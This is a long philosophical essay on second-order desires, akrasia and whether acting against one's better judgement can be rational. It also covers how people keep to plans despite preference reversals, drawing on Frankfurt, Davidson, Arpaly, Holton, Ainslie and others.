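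Lewis's theory explains why people's values tend to move them more easily than an appeal to a separate faculty of reason does, because someone who values health at least wants to want it. The theory also suggests a natural place to end the regress. If wanting to want something is valuing it, then wanting to want to want it is wanting to value it, which is a different attitude. A man who wishes he valued his health is hoping to acquire a value, and his wish does not decide between the values he already has.

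Frankfurt's doctor wants to want a drug only so that he can understand his patients, and he does not seem to value the drug. We could repair the definition of valuing as wanting to want by excluding desires that a person wants only as a means to something else. But then we have to know why the doctor wants the desire before we can say whether he values its object, and Watson would say that this reason is what mattered all along.

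The ideal conditions also limit how far we should trust someone's current second-order preferences. The smoker may long to be a non-smoker without having pictured an evening with his friends without a cigarette, or he may cling to smoking because he has never pictured a lung disease ward. On Lewis's theory, either omission could make his present wishes a poor guide. Imagining both would help, but he might then want to want two conflicting things. Nolan notes that Lewis declined to say how people should balance their values in such cases.

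### Two ways to restore harmony

The smoker would become just as consistent by ceasing to mind his craving as by losing it, so consistency does not favour his second-order preference. *It's Easy Being Free* makes this point against theories that identify people with a reflective "real self". When the two levels conflict, it may even be more rational to revise the second-order preference, because second-order volitions are arguably more responsive to reasons.

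Sometimes the second-order preference is plainly the one that should give way. Suppose a man wants to love opera because everyone at his firm does. He has given it every chance for ten years and is still bored. He might sensibly stop wishing he liked it and go to the football instead.

The paper also cites evidence that people readily change their ideas about themselves when a conflict between desires makes them uncomfortable. This makes the second route psychologically realistic but weakens the case for calling it rational, because someone who revises a wish to relieve discomfort is not obviously responding to reasons. Unlike the fox, who learned nothing about the grapes, the opera-goer has at least learned something about opera and himself.

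Bratman gives consistency a larger role. According to Brunero's *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Bratman holds that people can govern themselves only if they have a place where they stand, and that inconsistent intentions deprive them of one. Brunero disputes this as a basis for requirements of rationality. Even if Bratman is right, the smoker only has to stand somewhere, and he could stand with his craving.

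### A desire someone has learned to be ashamed of

It is easy to side with the smoker's second-order preference because we already think smoking is bad for him. Suppose instead that a man's parents taught him that dancing is wicked. He loves to dance and harms nobody by doing it, but he is ashamed of the desire and wants to be rid of it. His preferences have the same structure as the smoker's, but in his case the second-order preference is the one that looks suspect.

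Frankfurt's theory offers the dancer little help. If he is wholehearted in his shame, he is unfree whenever he gives in and dances. Bratman's theory might be no better, because a policy of ignoring the urge to dance could have shaped his weekends and friendships for twenty years. Lewis's theory gives him more of a chance, since he might lose the wish to be rid of his desire if he vividly imagined a life of dancing without shame. But his upbringing may have affected what he can imagine.

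Watson discusses two similar people. One thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees nothing to be said for acting on them. The other had a puritan upbringing and still feels inhibited, but now judges that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing. Watson treats the second person's inhibitions as leftovers of his upbringing, no more part of his values than hunger is, even if he expresses them in moral language. This is a good result for a dancer who no longer believes what his parents taught him. But if he still believes it in his cool moments, his shame is part of his values, and Watson's theory gives it authority.

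Other philosophers look at how the person came to have the second-order desire. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts these procedural accounts, which it associates with Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, with the structural accounts of Frankfurt and Bratman. A procedural theorist could discount the dancer's shame if his parents had frightened him into it. But nearly everyone gets their first values, including good ones, from their parents, so a procedural account needs to distinguish education from intimidation without just counting the lessons we dislike as intimidation.

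Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, reject the assumption that a person's reflective side is the real one. On their view, an action expresses a person to the degree that the motives behind it are well integrated with the rest of their personality. Integrated motives are deep and do not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. It makes no difference whether they come from reason or appetite. They developed the view partly to explain why we praise people who do the right thing against their own moral convictions, as Huckleberry Finn does when he helps a slave escape.

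The whole-self view works well for the dancer's case. His love of dancing may fit with his love of music, his closest friendships and his general belief that people should enjoy themselves if they hurt nobody. The shame conflicts with all of this. So he may express himself more fully when he dances than when he stays at home, whatever he says about it afterwards.

But how well a desire is integrated depends on his personality, which could have been different. If his shame is tied to his faith and his love for his parents, it may be as deep as his desire to dance, or deeper. That wouldn't make dancing any more harmful. The smoker's craving might also be well integrated, if it is tied to his morning coffee, his breaks at work and most of his friendships. Arpaly and Schroeder set out to explain when people deserve praise or blame for what they do, and an action can express someone's whole personality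 and still be a bad idea.

### Criticizing one's own preferences

The psychologist Keith Stanovich gives a reason to take second-order preferences into account despite these difficulties. He sees the ability to criticize one's own desires as a distinctive part of human rationality. *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) connects this ability with Elster's broad theory of rationality. People who criticize their own desires look for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration, or consistency between first-order and second-order preferences.

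Stanovich distinguishes the ability to form second-order preferences from the motive for using it, which he takes to be a desire to act in accordance with reasons. Two people may be equally able to examine their desires, but only one may be motivated to do so. He expects this motive to help explain why some people try harder than others to integrate their preferences. He also cites preliminary research on related traits suggesting that psychologists could measure it.

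Stanovich observes that humans are often less rational than bees, if rationality means only conforming to the consistency axioms of decision theory. One reason is that people, unlike bees, criticize and struggle with their own desires. This struggle may make their first-order preferences less stable and their choices more dependent on how and where the options arise.

Stanovich also avoids treating the highest level as the true self. A third-order preference can support or undermine the smoker's wish to quit, depending on whether he would rather keep that wish or his taste for cigarettes. Stanovich borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who imagined sailors repairing a boat at sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks to do it, and those may be rotten too.

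This is a more believable picture of reflection than a climb through ever higher levels, and it avoids Watson's regress without needing a top level. It also lets criticism run in both directions. The dancer could use his belief that harmless pleasures need no excuse to examine his shame, or use his shame to examine the belief. If he did the latter, he might judge, all things considered, that he should stay at home. If he then freely went dancing while still holding that judgement, he would be akratic, but it is hard to wish that he had shown more self-control.

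## Can it be rational to act against one's better judgement?

The dancer who goes out while judging that he should stay at home seems irrational, even to people who are glad he went. Donald Davidson gave the standard explanation for this in a 1970 paper on weakness of will.

### Davidson's principle of continence

Davidson was certain that akrasia happens, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule it out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the first is that if people want to do one thing more than another and believe they are free to do either, they will do the one they want more if they intentionally do either. The second is that people who judge one action better than another want to do it more. Together, these principles seem to imply that nobody intentionally does what they judge to be worse.

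Davidson's solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgement. A conditional judgement compares options in light of certain considerations, whereas an all-out judgement simply ranks one above the other. Someone can judge one option better in light of everything relevant and still not judge it better all-out. The encyclopedia compares this to Hercule Poirot, who may see that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it.

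Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the distinction to a woman offered cake. She judges that refusing is best given everything she knows, including the effect on her health, but that eating is best given the taste alone. She bases her all-out judgement on the taste alone and eats the cake. She has done what she wanted more and has not contradicted herself, so both of Davidson's principles hold.

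But she has broken what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires people to perform the action they judge best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. She has a reason to eat the cake, since it is delicious, but no reason to eat it *rather than* refuse it, because she has already counted the taste and found that her health matters more. Davidson thought that an akratic person recognizes "something essentially surd", or senseless, in their own behaviour. On this account the woman is irrational by her own lights, and we can criticize her without deciding for ourselves whether she should eat the cake.

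Many philosophers think that Davidson left out the plainest cases of akrasia. Michael Bratman describes a depressed man who is deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he could think it best to drink, he replies that he thinks it best to abstain but is drinking anyway. He seems to be acting against an all-out judgement, which Davidson's two principles rule out. This is a problem for Davidson's account of how akrasia is possible, but not for his account of what is wrong with it, since the drinker is, if anything, more clearly at odds with himself than the woman with the cake.

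### When the judgement is the mistake

Robert Audi (1990), Alison McIntyre (1990) and Nomy Arpaly (2000) questioned whether akrasia has to be irrational. A person's better judgement can be mistaken or unjustified like any other judgement. If someone has overlooked an important consideration, wrongly dismissed it or given it too little weight, McIntyre argued, they may have most reason to do what they are akratically doing. On Audi's holistic view, an action can be rational because it fits the person's beliefs and desires as a whole, even if it does not fit their better judgement.

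Arpaly's example is Sam, a student who concludes that he should live as a hermit in order to study, and then fails to do it. Suppose Sam has always worked badly when lonely, and ignored this when he made his plan. Some friends knock on his door and he goes out with them, still thinking he should be at his desk. He has broken the principle of continence, but staying in would have meant following a plan that made no sense given what he knew about himself.

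Arpaly leaves room for criticism of people like Sam. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue* in which she writes that, in some cases, following the judgement would make a person significantly irrational, while acting akratically would make her "only trivially so".

It also matters why Sam goes out. If he is bored and would have gone out whatever his plan was, he is merely lucky that the plan was a bad one. Arpaly's defence works better for someone who is moved by the reasons they overlooked when judging what to do, as in her example of Emily.

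Emily has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. She sometimes reconsiders, but discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and concludes that she should continue. In fact, her talents do not suit a career in chemistry, and the students who are thriving are very different from her. Suppose that she quits on impulse because of her feelings, while still judging that she should stay. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally without knowing it. Quitting conflicts with one of her beliefs but coheres with many more of her beliefs and desires, and in Arpaly's view a person's best judgement "is just another belief".

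That last claim seems too strong. Emily's judgement is supposed to take account of her other beliefs and desires, so ignoring it is not like ignoring a belief about the weather. Feelings can also be wrong. Another student might be just as restless because she is homesick in her first term, and she should probably stay. But Arpaly is right that reaching a judgement by deliberating does not make it a good one.

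Arpaly accepts that her view does not give Emily any advice. Emily cannot sensibly decide to be akratic, because if she concluded that quitting was better, she would no longer be acting against her judgement when she quit. Other people can see that it was rational for her to quit, but she would have to change her mind to see it herself.

### What Huckleberry Finn believed

The most famous example in this debate comes from Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is running away from an abusive home with his friend Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck becomes convinced that he should turn Jim in, and paddles off to do it. But when he meets two slave hunters, he can't go through with it. He tells them that the man on his raft is white, and then leads them to believe that the man is his father and has smallpox.

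Jonathan Bennett introduced the episode to philosophers in 1974 as a conflict between morality and sympathy. McIntyre discussed it as a case of faulty judgement, since Huck had thought mainly about the property rights of Miss Watson, Jim's owner, and left out his own affection for Jim. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call it inverse akrasia, akratically doing the right thing while believing it is wrong. They think Huck responds to genuine moral reasons without knowing it.

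Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck had a better judgement to act against. Twain added some lines to this episode for a reading tour about ten years after writing the novel. In them, Huck says as he paddles away from the raft that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong", and a little later that he just let go and gave up. Holton concludes that Huck keeps going because of his earlier resolution, not out of conviction, and that he has no settled view when he lies to the slave hunters. Huck may be weak-willed, because he abandons a resolution, but he is confused rather than akratic.

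The novel itself is less clear. Huck returns to the raft feeling bad because he "knowed very well I had done wrong". Holton suggests that Huck is reporting what his conscience tells him, not what he believes. In another passage that Twain wrote for the tour, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week whichever choice he had made. This supports Holton's reading, but Twain wrote this passage, too, after the novel. Someone who has read only the published novel could reasonably think that Huck believed he was doing wrong.

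Arpaly replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. Holton thinks the correct reading matters more than this suggests, because philosophers want to know how people actually behave, and a fictional case helps only if it is realistic. He also rejects another of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, Oskar Schindler as Steven Spielberg's film portrays him. Drawing on the book on which the film is based, Holton argues that Schindler always knew his efforts to save his workers were morally required.

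However, Holton accepts that people often akratically abandon mistaken views about what is best and do the right thing. He doubts only that they often act for moral reasons without being at all aware of it. His argument therefore removes the best-known example used to defend rational akrasia, but it does not rule out others.

Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, questions more generally how we can identify such cases. If Huck did the right thing for the right reasons, why insist that he still judged it better to turn Jim in? Tenenbaum's own example of akrasia is a divorce lawyer who tells a famous client's salacious story at a party. The lawyer knows that this is unfair to the client and could end his career, has often resisted the temptation before, and regrets it immediately. Saying that he briefly changed his mind would be a more complicated explanation, and it would make him no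 less irrational than akrasia does, because he would have dropped a well-grounded judgement for reasons he could see were bad and then returned to it at once without learning anything new.

We can be confident that the lawyer is akratic because his judgement was stable and well grounded. This is a problem for defenders of rational akrasia, who need examples of people whose judgements are badly grounded. The worse the grounds, the easier it is to suppose that the person gave up the judgement as they acted. Emily is a better example than Huck because she has reached the same conclusion many times, and we can easily imagine her handing in her student card convinced that she is ruining her life.

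### A good action and a conflict of attitudes

Even if Emily is akratic and has most reason to leave, defenders of the usual view can still say that her practical reasoning is defective, because she has acted against her own conclusion about what to do. They can grant that her action is substantively rational while holding that her attitudes are structurally irrational.

Brunero uses a similar point against two defences of rational akrasia. He argues that akratic people are not rational just because they do what they have most reason to do, or just because their attitudes are more coherent overall than if they had followed their judgement. Someone who corrects nine mistakes in a tax return and adds a new one has improved it, but has still made a mistake. Similarly, Emily's decision to quit may fit most of what she believes and wants, but it conflicts with her judgement that she should stay.

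This is a good reply to the claim that Emily is simply rational. It is less effective against Arpaly's comparative claim, since a small conflict may be worth accepting to avoid a larger one.

Brunero leaves open another possibility, in which someone has justified but misleading beliefs about what they ought to believe. Recent work on epistemic akrasia (believing something while believing that one's evidence does not support it) examines such cases. Suppose a pharmacist calculates a dose correctly, but a reliable colleague then tells her, wrongly, that her tea contained a sedative that impairs arithmetic. She now has good evidence that the dose is right and good evidence that her calculation does not support it.

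According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers think it can be rational to hold both beliefs in a situation like this. Sophie Horowitz thinks the combination is rationally unstable, and Daniel Greco regards epistemic and practical akrasia as kinds of inner fragmentation. If the first group is right, conflicting attitudes do not always show that someone has reasoned badly. But the pharmacist has good grounds for both beliefs, whereas Sam's plan was poorly supported from the start. Most of us would also want the pharmacist to redo the calculation before she gives anyone the medicine.

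Caring only about removing the conflict would also be a mistake. The woman with an early train to catch starts another episode while judging that she should go to bed. If akrasia is always irrational and a change of mind is not, she can avoid the charge of irrationality by deciding she will sleep on the train. In a 2006 paper, McIntyre objected that this gives people a perverse incentive to rationalize. She thought staying clear-headed about one's reasons while giving in to temptation could be "a modest accomplishment". The woman who admits that she should be in bed is also more likely to go to bed after this episode.

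### Mistrusting one's own judgement

Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, argues that akrasia is always incoherent, but he agrees with Arpaly and others that people sometimes have good grounds to mistrust their own judgement. He thinks they should then abandon the judgement rather than act against it.

His argument depends on how we state the requirement that akratic people break. There are two versions:

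- **Narrow scope:** If you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow version, if Huck judges that he ought to betray Jim, rationality requires him to intend to betray Jim. It seems wrong that he could create such a requirement just by reaching a terrible conclusion. The wide version forbids only holding the judgement without forming the intention, so Huck can satisfy it by giving up the judgement.

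The philosopher John Broome defended the wide version for this kind of reason. Niko Kolodny objected that people cannot reason from the lack of an intention to giving up a judgement, because the lack of an intention, unlike a judgement, has no content to reason from.

Hinchman replies that failing to form an intention can be more than the mere absence of one. Suppose a woman concludes that she should invite someone she has just started seeing away for the weekend. She reaches for her phone but pulls back. She may simply be afraid, in which case she should probably make the call. But she may feel that she is not a good judge of the matter at the moment. As her doubt grows, she starts to deliberate again, and so gives up her conclusion. She may have begun to doubt herself without noticing any new reason against the trip. For a few moments she was akratic, and therefore incoherent, but Hinchman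 thinks the process that took her through this state was rational.

On this view, Sam should let his reluctance make him reconsider whether to live as a hermit, rather than bolt the door or slip out feeling guilty. Hinchman adds that someone who expects to resist such a plan may do better not to adopt it.

The philosopher Karen Jones had tried to defend rational akrasia in a different way. People monitor their emotions and habits, and learn which ones they can rely on. For example, an experienced nurse might judge that a patient is well enough to go home but be unable to sign the discharge form because something about his colour bothers her. If she would distrust her judgement on closer inspection, Jones would say that her hesitation is a better expression of her commitment to being guided by reasons than her judgement is.

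Hinchman thinks this commitment requires more of the nurse. She should go back and look at the patient, then either sign the form or change her mind, rather than leave the form unsigned all afternoon while still judging that he can go. This seems right, and unlike Arpaly's account, it gives people something they can do.

But on Hinchman's view, the rational way to resolve the conflict depends on whether the judgement is trustworthy from the person's own point of view. Hinchman imagines a reversed Huck who judges that he ought to help Jim escape, finds that he can't bring himself to break the law, and gives up the judgement. If the judgement seemed rash to him, Hinchman would count his reasoning as praiseworthy, even though he has abandoned the better course. People can therefore recover their coherence by giving up a judgement and still act badly.

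Reconsidering also takes time, and Huck has only a few seconds with the slave hunters. If he still believes that he ought to betray Jim, it is better for him to lie first and think afterwards. Hinchman can say that Huck is incoherent while he is lying, and Arpaly can say that he would have been more irrational if he had told the truth. These claims are compatible, and they suggest that whether someone is ever akratic matters less than what they do about it when they have the chance to think.

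### Two best judgements

The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that akrasia can be rational even when the person's judgement is not mistaken. In *multiplicity self narrative and akrasia*, he imagines someone who values family slightly more than work when at home, and the reverse when at work. He describes this person as having a family self and a work self, though he does not insist that they are literally separate. The two selves have to share a life, so it is useful for them to act on a compromise, such as leaving for work at 9.

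One morning the family self is in control and would rather leave at 10. It cares more about staying in bed than about cooperating with the work self. The person might then think, without contradiction, "I have most reason to leave at 9, but the part of me currently in control has most reason to leave at 10." If they leave at 10, they act against the more comprehensive of their two best judgements but follow the other.

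Sebo compares a person's idea of themselves as a whole to a centre of gravity. It is a simplified average of how they think and feel in different situations, and it helps them explain and plan their life. But the current self is the one who acts. Sebo therefore thinks that when someone rationally makes one judgement for their self as a whole and another for their current self, they should, other things being equal, act on the one for their current self.

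He does not think this will happen often. The two selves usually have many aims that depend on cooperation, so even the family self will normally have most reason to leave at 9. They are also likely to be equally good judges of what will make the person happy, so each should take the other's view seriously. Even when akrasia is rational, it can be blameworthy. A drinking self that never considers the other selves is selfish, and the person may be justified in asking a friend to take away their car keys.

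It is doubtful, though, whether this is still akrasia. Sebo compares his case to that of someone who smokes cannabis although his community thinks it wrong. That person is not akratic, because the judgement he defies belongs to other people. If the current self is the real agent, the person who stays in bed is also doing what the agent judges best. Sebo answers that we identify with ourselves as a whole much more than with any community. But the more the person identifies with the judgement that they should leave at 9, the harder it is to see why they may ignore it. Staying in bed also affects more than the current self, since the whole person arrives late and the work self has to apologize.

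Sebo's proposal is more convincing as an account of how akrasia feels. People do say that part of them wanted to stay in bed, and they can find their own behaviour baffling if they expect to have the same priorities all day.

### What draws people to the akratic course

Amélie Rorty asked what makes the akratic course attractive to someone who judges against it. She thought it often dominates the person's attention and may also be strongly habitual. Other people can also make it more attractive. We follow charismatic leaders, catch the moods of those around us or react against them, and slip into the roles others give us.

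Suppose a man is having dinner with his colleagues when one of them tells a cruel joke about a trainee. He judges that he should object, but he laughs. His attention, like everyone else's, is on the joker. He has laughed at this colleague's jokes for years, and everyone else is laughing too.

Rorty did not regard any of this as pathological. Attention, habit and responsiveness to others are relatively automatic, though what people do under their influence is still voluntary. People rely on these functions all the time to notice brake lights when driving, to get washed and dressed in the morning, and to hold a conversation. In *The Lures of Akrasia* (2017), Rorty holds that the lures of akrasia also operate in ordinary psychological life. They are powerful because they give a person in conflict something to do, though not what their judgement favours. The man at dinner might have needed a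 minute to work out what to say, but he could laugh without thinking.

This is one reason to be wary of the phrase "weakness of will", which Rorty considered profoundly misleading. The man does not seem to have struggled and run out of strength. Rorty also warned that we can easily be wrong when we call someone akratic, partly because such behaviour has several causes at once. The man may have laughed out of habit or fear, or because for a moment he found the joke funny and saw no need to object.

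Her account also helps explain why akrasia lasts. Snellen (2023) argues that people can tolerate the discomfort of acting against their principles, without changing either their habits or their principles, because the conflict is not always present. She cites Aristotle's comparison of akrasia to epilepsy in support. Following Rorty, she adds that akratic habits are especially hard to break because they have social and political sources. The man may sincerely resolve to speak up next time, but he will face the same social pressure from his colleagues.

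We now understand why he laughed, but we have not found a good reason for it. If the others had stayed silent, the same responsiveness to their mood might have kept him silent too, whether or not the joke was cruel. He could say that laughing kept the peace. That is a reason to laugh, but if he had already weighed it when he judged that he should object, it does not justify his laughing by his own standards.

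## How do people hold to a plan when their preferences shift?

The man who laughed at the cruel joke may decide on the way home to object next time, and sincerely prefer to do so. That preference is easy to keep for now, but many preferences reverse when the time to act is near. A woman may prefer at breakfast to have fruit after dinner, prefer cake when the waiter comes, and prefer fruit again by bedtime, without having learned anything new about cake. If her judgement changes along with her preference, she is not akratic when she orders the cake, but she still hasn't followed her plan.

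### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, traced such reversals to the way people discount rewards they have to wait for. Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, used this formula:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k is a constant that measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day, and that a woman can have a reward of 60 on a certain day or 100 the day after. When the day comes, the 60 is worth its full value and the 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 1), or 50, so she takes the 60. But ten days beforehand, the smaller reward is worth 60 / 11, or 5.45, and the larger one 100 / 12, or 8.33, so she plans to wait for the larger. She changes her mind half a day before the smaller reward is due, when both are worth 40.

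This is present bias. She gives extra weight to immediate rewards, so her preference reverses as a reward comes near. Impatience alone would not cause this reversal. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value for each day of delay. If her rewards lost half their value each day, she would be impatient, but she would prefer the 60 from any distance, always by six to five.

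In the experiments that Ainslie reviewed, people and animals tended to choose the larger reward when both were distant and to switch to the smaller one as it drew near. Both rewards were of the same kind, so different discount rates for different kinds of reward, such as drunkenness and sobriety, cannot explain the switch. Ainslie thought the hyperbolic formula fitted the results best. The economist David Laibson proposed a different curve that also produces reversals, which gives immediate rewards extra weight and discounts all later ones exponentially.

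### Choosing a whole series at once

Suppose the woman will face the same choice every five days, starting now, and has to settle several of the choices together.

| What she compares | Smaller, sooner | Larger, later |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, ten days ahead | 5.45 | 8.33 |
| One pair, on the day | 60 | 50 |
| Four pairs together, starting now | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Five pairs together, starting now | 82.1 | 83.0 |

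In the first pair, the smaller reward is worth 10 more to her than the larger one. In the later pairs, the larger reward is worth more to her because both rewards are still far off. Its advantage in the second, third and fourth pairs totals 9.3, which is just short of 10, and the fifth pair raises the total to 11 by adding 1.7. With exponential discounting, bundling the choices would make no difference, since she would prefer the same reward in every pair.

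Ainslie reports an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, who had students choose between a sum of money immediately and a larger sum a week later, once a week for five weeks. Students who had to choose for all five weeks at once picked the larger sums substantially more often than students who chose week by week. The effect was even greater with pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats that chose for three trials at a time.

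Outside the laboratory, nobody makes the woman choose for all five occasions at once. She could take the 60 today and plan to wait on the other four, which is worth more to her now (93.0) than either bundled option. In Ainslie's theory of willpower, she might still wait today because she follows a personal rule and treats today's choice as a test case. If she gives in today, she will expect to give in next time, and will then have less reason to hold out. Ainslie compares her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates. Her later self cannot punish her earlier self, but a lapse now can act much like punishment by making later lapses more likely.

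Monterosso and Ainslie imagine a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel told her that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she did now, refusing a cigarette tonight would seem pointless. If the angel told her that she would never smoke again after today, one last cigarette would seem harmless. She has a reason to refuse it only while her future smoking is in doubt, so Ainslie concludes that tonight's cigarette matters as a precedent.

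Elster used this sort of reasoning himself on a steep ride home from work. Halfway up the hill he would think of walking today and cycling tomorrow, and then ask himself what was so special about tomorrow. The thought kept him on the bicycle, but he regards it as magical thinking, since getting off today would not make him any less able to stay on tomorrow. He was therefore using one kind of irrationality to fight another.

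His criticism applies to anyone who treats today's choice as only a sign of what they will do later. It is less damaging if the choice changes what they expect of themselves, because that expectation can affect their later efforts. Kirby and Guastello found some improvement when they merely suggested to students that a present choice might indicate later ones.

The woman can reasonably follow the rule without being certain that one lapse would ruin everything. Suppose that waiting today guarantees that she will wait on the other four occasions. Then the rule is worth following if she thinks a lapse is at least 91% likely to make her give in on all of them. With ten pairs instead of five, the figure falls to about 61%. A longer series therefore makes the rule easier to defend, though even 61% is a pessimistic estimate of the effect of one lapse.

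### Ropes, resolutions and rules

People remain free to break a personal rule. With precommitment, they restrict their own later options so that they cannot act on a changed preference. The standard example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. *Self-control and Akrasia* describes what could happen without the ropes. Ulysses might jump overboard while still judging that he should stay, or the Sirens' song might change his judgement or his resolve. The ropes would hold him in any of these cases, so he does not have to predict how he will go wrong.

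Most people can't make it impossible to give in, but they can attach a penalty to giving in or a bonus to waiting, put a delay between choosing a reward and receiving it, or avoid whatever sets off the craving. Elster describes a clinic in Denver that combined a penalty with a delay. Doctors addicted to cocaine could write a letter to the state medical board, confessing to drug use and asking it to revoke their licence. The clinic would post the letter if the doctor tested positive. Doctors could withdraw by giving two weeks' notice, which they could cancel before the two weeks ended. Many gave notice, but all of them cancelled it in time.

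Precommitment with human helpers works only if the helpers can refuse new orders. Samuel Taylor Coleridge hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops, where he bought opium. When the man blocked a doorway, Coleridge said there was an emergency and threatened to sue him for assault.

People can hold to a plan without others' help by making a resolution. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form to defeat contrary desires they expect to have. He argues that people keep them by refusing to reconsider them. Reconsidering a resolution means suspending it while thinking it over again, whereas rehearsing it means only reminding oneself of it and perhaps of the reasons for it. A smoker who has just quit needs to rehearse his resolution, because if he never thinks about cigarettes he may light one out of habit. But if he suspends the resolution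 to reconsider it during a craving, the force of the craving will keep him from restoring it.

Holton draws on experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel. Children could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came and get two. They were far worse at waiting if they could see the cookies, even the two they would get for waiting. The children who held out covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one managed to fall asleep. Some occasionally reminded themselves quietly that they were waiting for two cookies.

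Ainslie thinks that refusing to re-examine a choice is a much weaker device than a rule. He compares looking away from temptation to holding one's breath, which may help with a moment of panic but not with an addiction, because the craving lasts for hours or days and forces the person to reconsider. Mischel's experiments cannot settle this, since a child's wait ends when the adult walks in. Holton can reply that a smoker who rehearses his resolution is not looking away from anything. But he admits that rehearsal often turns into reconsideration, even when people concentrate on the benefits of holding out.

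Holton has doubts about rules too. On one version of the theory, a smoker resists because she believes she will quit for good if she refuses this cigarette and never quit if she smokes it. The second belief is hard to keep up if she knows many people quit only after several attempts. A weaker belief could be enough, judging by the figures for the five pairs. Holton also thinks the theory misdescribes what resisting is like, because a smoker who was simply following her stronger desire should not have to struggle as she does.

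Philosophers often describe a resolution as having two parts. The smoker intends not to smoke, and she also has a second-order intention or preference to stand by that intention. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) asks why the second part should withstand temptation any better than the first, since temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. There seems to be no general reason why it should. The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving may lead her to give her cigarettes away in the morning but have little influence on her at midnight.

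### When self-control backfires

Bovens (1999), in *The two faces of akratics anonymous*, invents a narrator who has struggled with weakness of will all his life. He and his brother quit smoking on the same day. The brother tells nobody, while the narrator tells all his friends so that shame will stop him from smoking. The narrator also moves to the suburbs so that his favourite bar is an hour away. His methods work, but he now fears derision and will suffer much more than his brother if he slips.

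He also loses pleasures that he never meant to give up. He used to enjoy a latte or a dinner party without thinking about it. Now he enjoys them as things he is permitted, unlike smoking, and they no longer feel spontaneous. Elster had noticed a similar loss from self-binding in an earlier book, where he described it as perhaps "the sense of adventure".

The narrator discovers that other people take the opposite approach and arrange their lives so that giving in becomes worthwhile. For instance, a man who cannot stop talking might become a philosopher. Talking is then his job, so he no longer acts against his better judgement when he talks. This is a sensible way to treat a harmless weakness, but it would not work for smoking, which damages the lungs whatever the smoker's career.

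Personal rules can cause trouble as well. A vague rule is easy to get round. Immanuel Kant allowed himself one pipe after breakfast, but over the years he bought bigger pipes. A strict rule is safer, but people may follow it when it makes no sense. Elster imagines a man who has vowed to brush his teeth every night, finds himself without a toothbrush, and walks five miles through a blizzard to buy one. The man fears that a single exception would lead to others until he gave up the rule and eventually lost his teeth.

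Ainslie thinks that relying heavily on rules harms people in several ways. They find it harder to enjoy an experience for its own sake when they treat it as a test, and they may replace sensible standards with ones that are easy to measure. A dieter might count calories so carefully that she stops noticing whether she is hungry. She also has an incentive not to notice her lapses, since a lapse she does not recognize cannot set a precedent. If she does notice one, she may lose hope and find it harder to resist next time. In a computer game that Monterosso, Ainslie and others used to model this process, uncooperative moves damaged cooperation more, and for longer, than cooperative moves restored it.

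### Is it irrational to resist?

Ulysses was not irrational to have himself tied to the mast, since he expected to give in to the Sirens otherwise. Elster calls such precautions a second-best form of rationality. It is less clear whether someone who stays free to give in, but resists anyway, is being rational.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) considers someone who wants to watch one episode of a show during her coffee break and then get back to work. After the first episode she will prefer to watch a second, and after the second she will wish she had stopped at one. If she foresees this and always acts on her current preference, she will not watch anything, even though she prefers one episode to none throughout. She would do better if she could stop after the first, but that would require acting against her preference at that moment.

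The philosopher David Gauthier argued that we should judge a person's whole way of deciding, rather than each choice separately, by how well it serves their preferences. He used a case from David Hume in which two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. Both do better if they help each other than if they work alone, but the farmer who gets help first has nothing further to gain by returning it. If he is the kind of person who keeps his word, and his neighbour knows it, he will get the help. He is therefore better off keeping his word, even though he then has to spend a day working for his neighbour.

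The 2017 paper replies that, even if this argument works for the farmers, it does not work for the viewer. We can use the farmers' preferences to compare policies because they stay the same, but the viewer's change, and after the first episode the policy she likes best is one that lets her watch two. The paper concludes that, unless someone finds a better argument, either resisting temptation is irrational or we should not judge what she does by her preferences among the outcomes. It favours the second view, because if we judge her by something stable, such as what she values, it is rational for her to stop simply because stopping is best.

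This conclusion fits Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing. If, when the next episode begins, the viewer still wishes she wanted to get back to work, this second-order preference may be a sign of what she values. But the wish could fade along with her first-order preference, and then it would not give us a stable standard.

Bales and Handfield (2021) argue instead that resolutions themselves provide reasons. On their account, the viewer's resolution gives her a reason to stop that she would not otherwise have had. This explains why breaking a resolution seems worse than changing one's mind about lunch. But the reason cannot be very strong, or people could make a foolish plan sensible just by resolving to carry it out.

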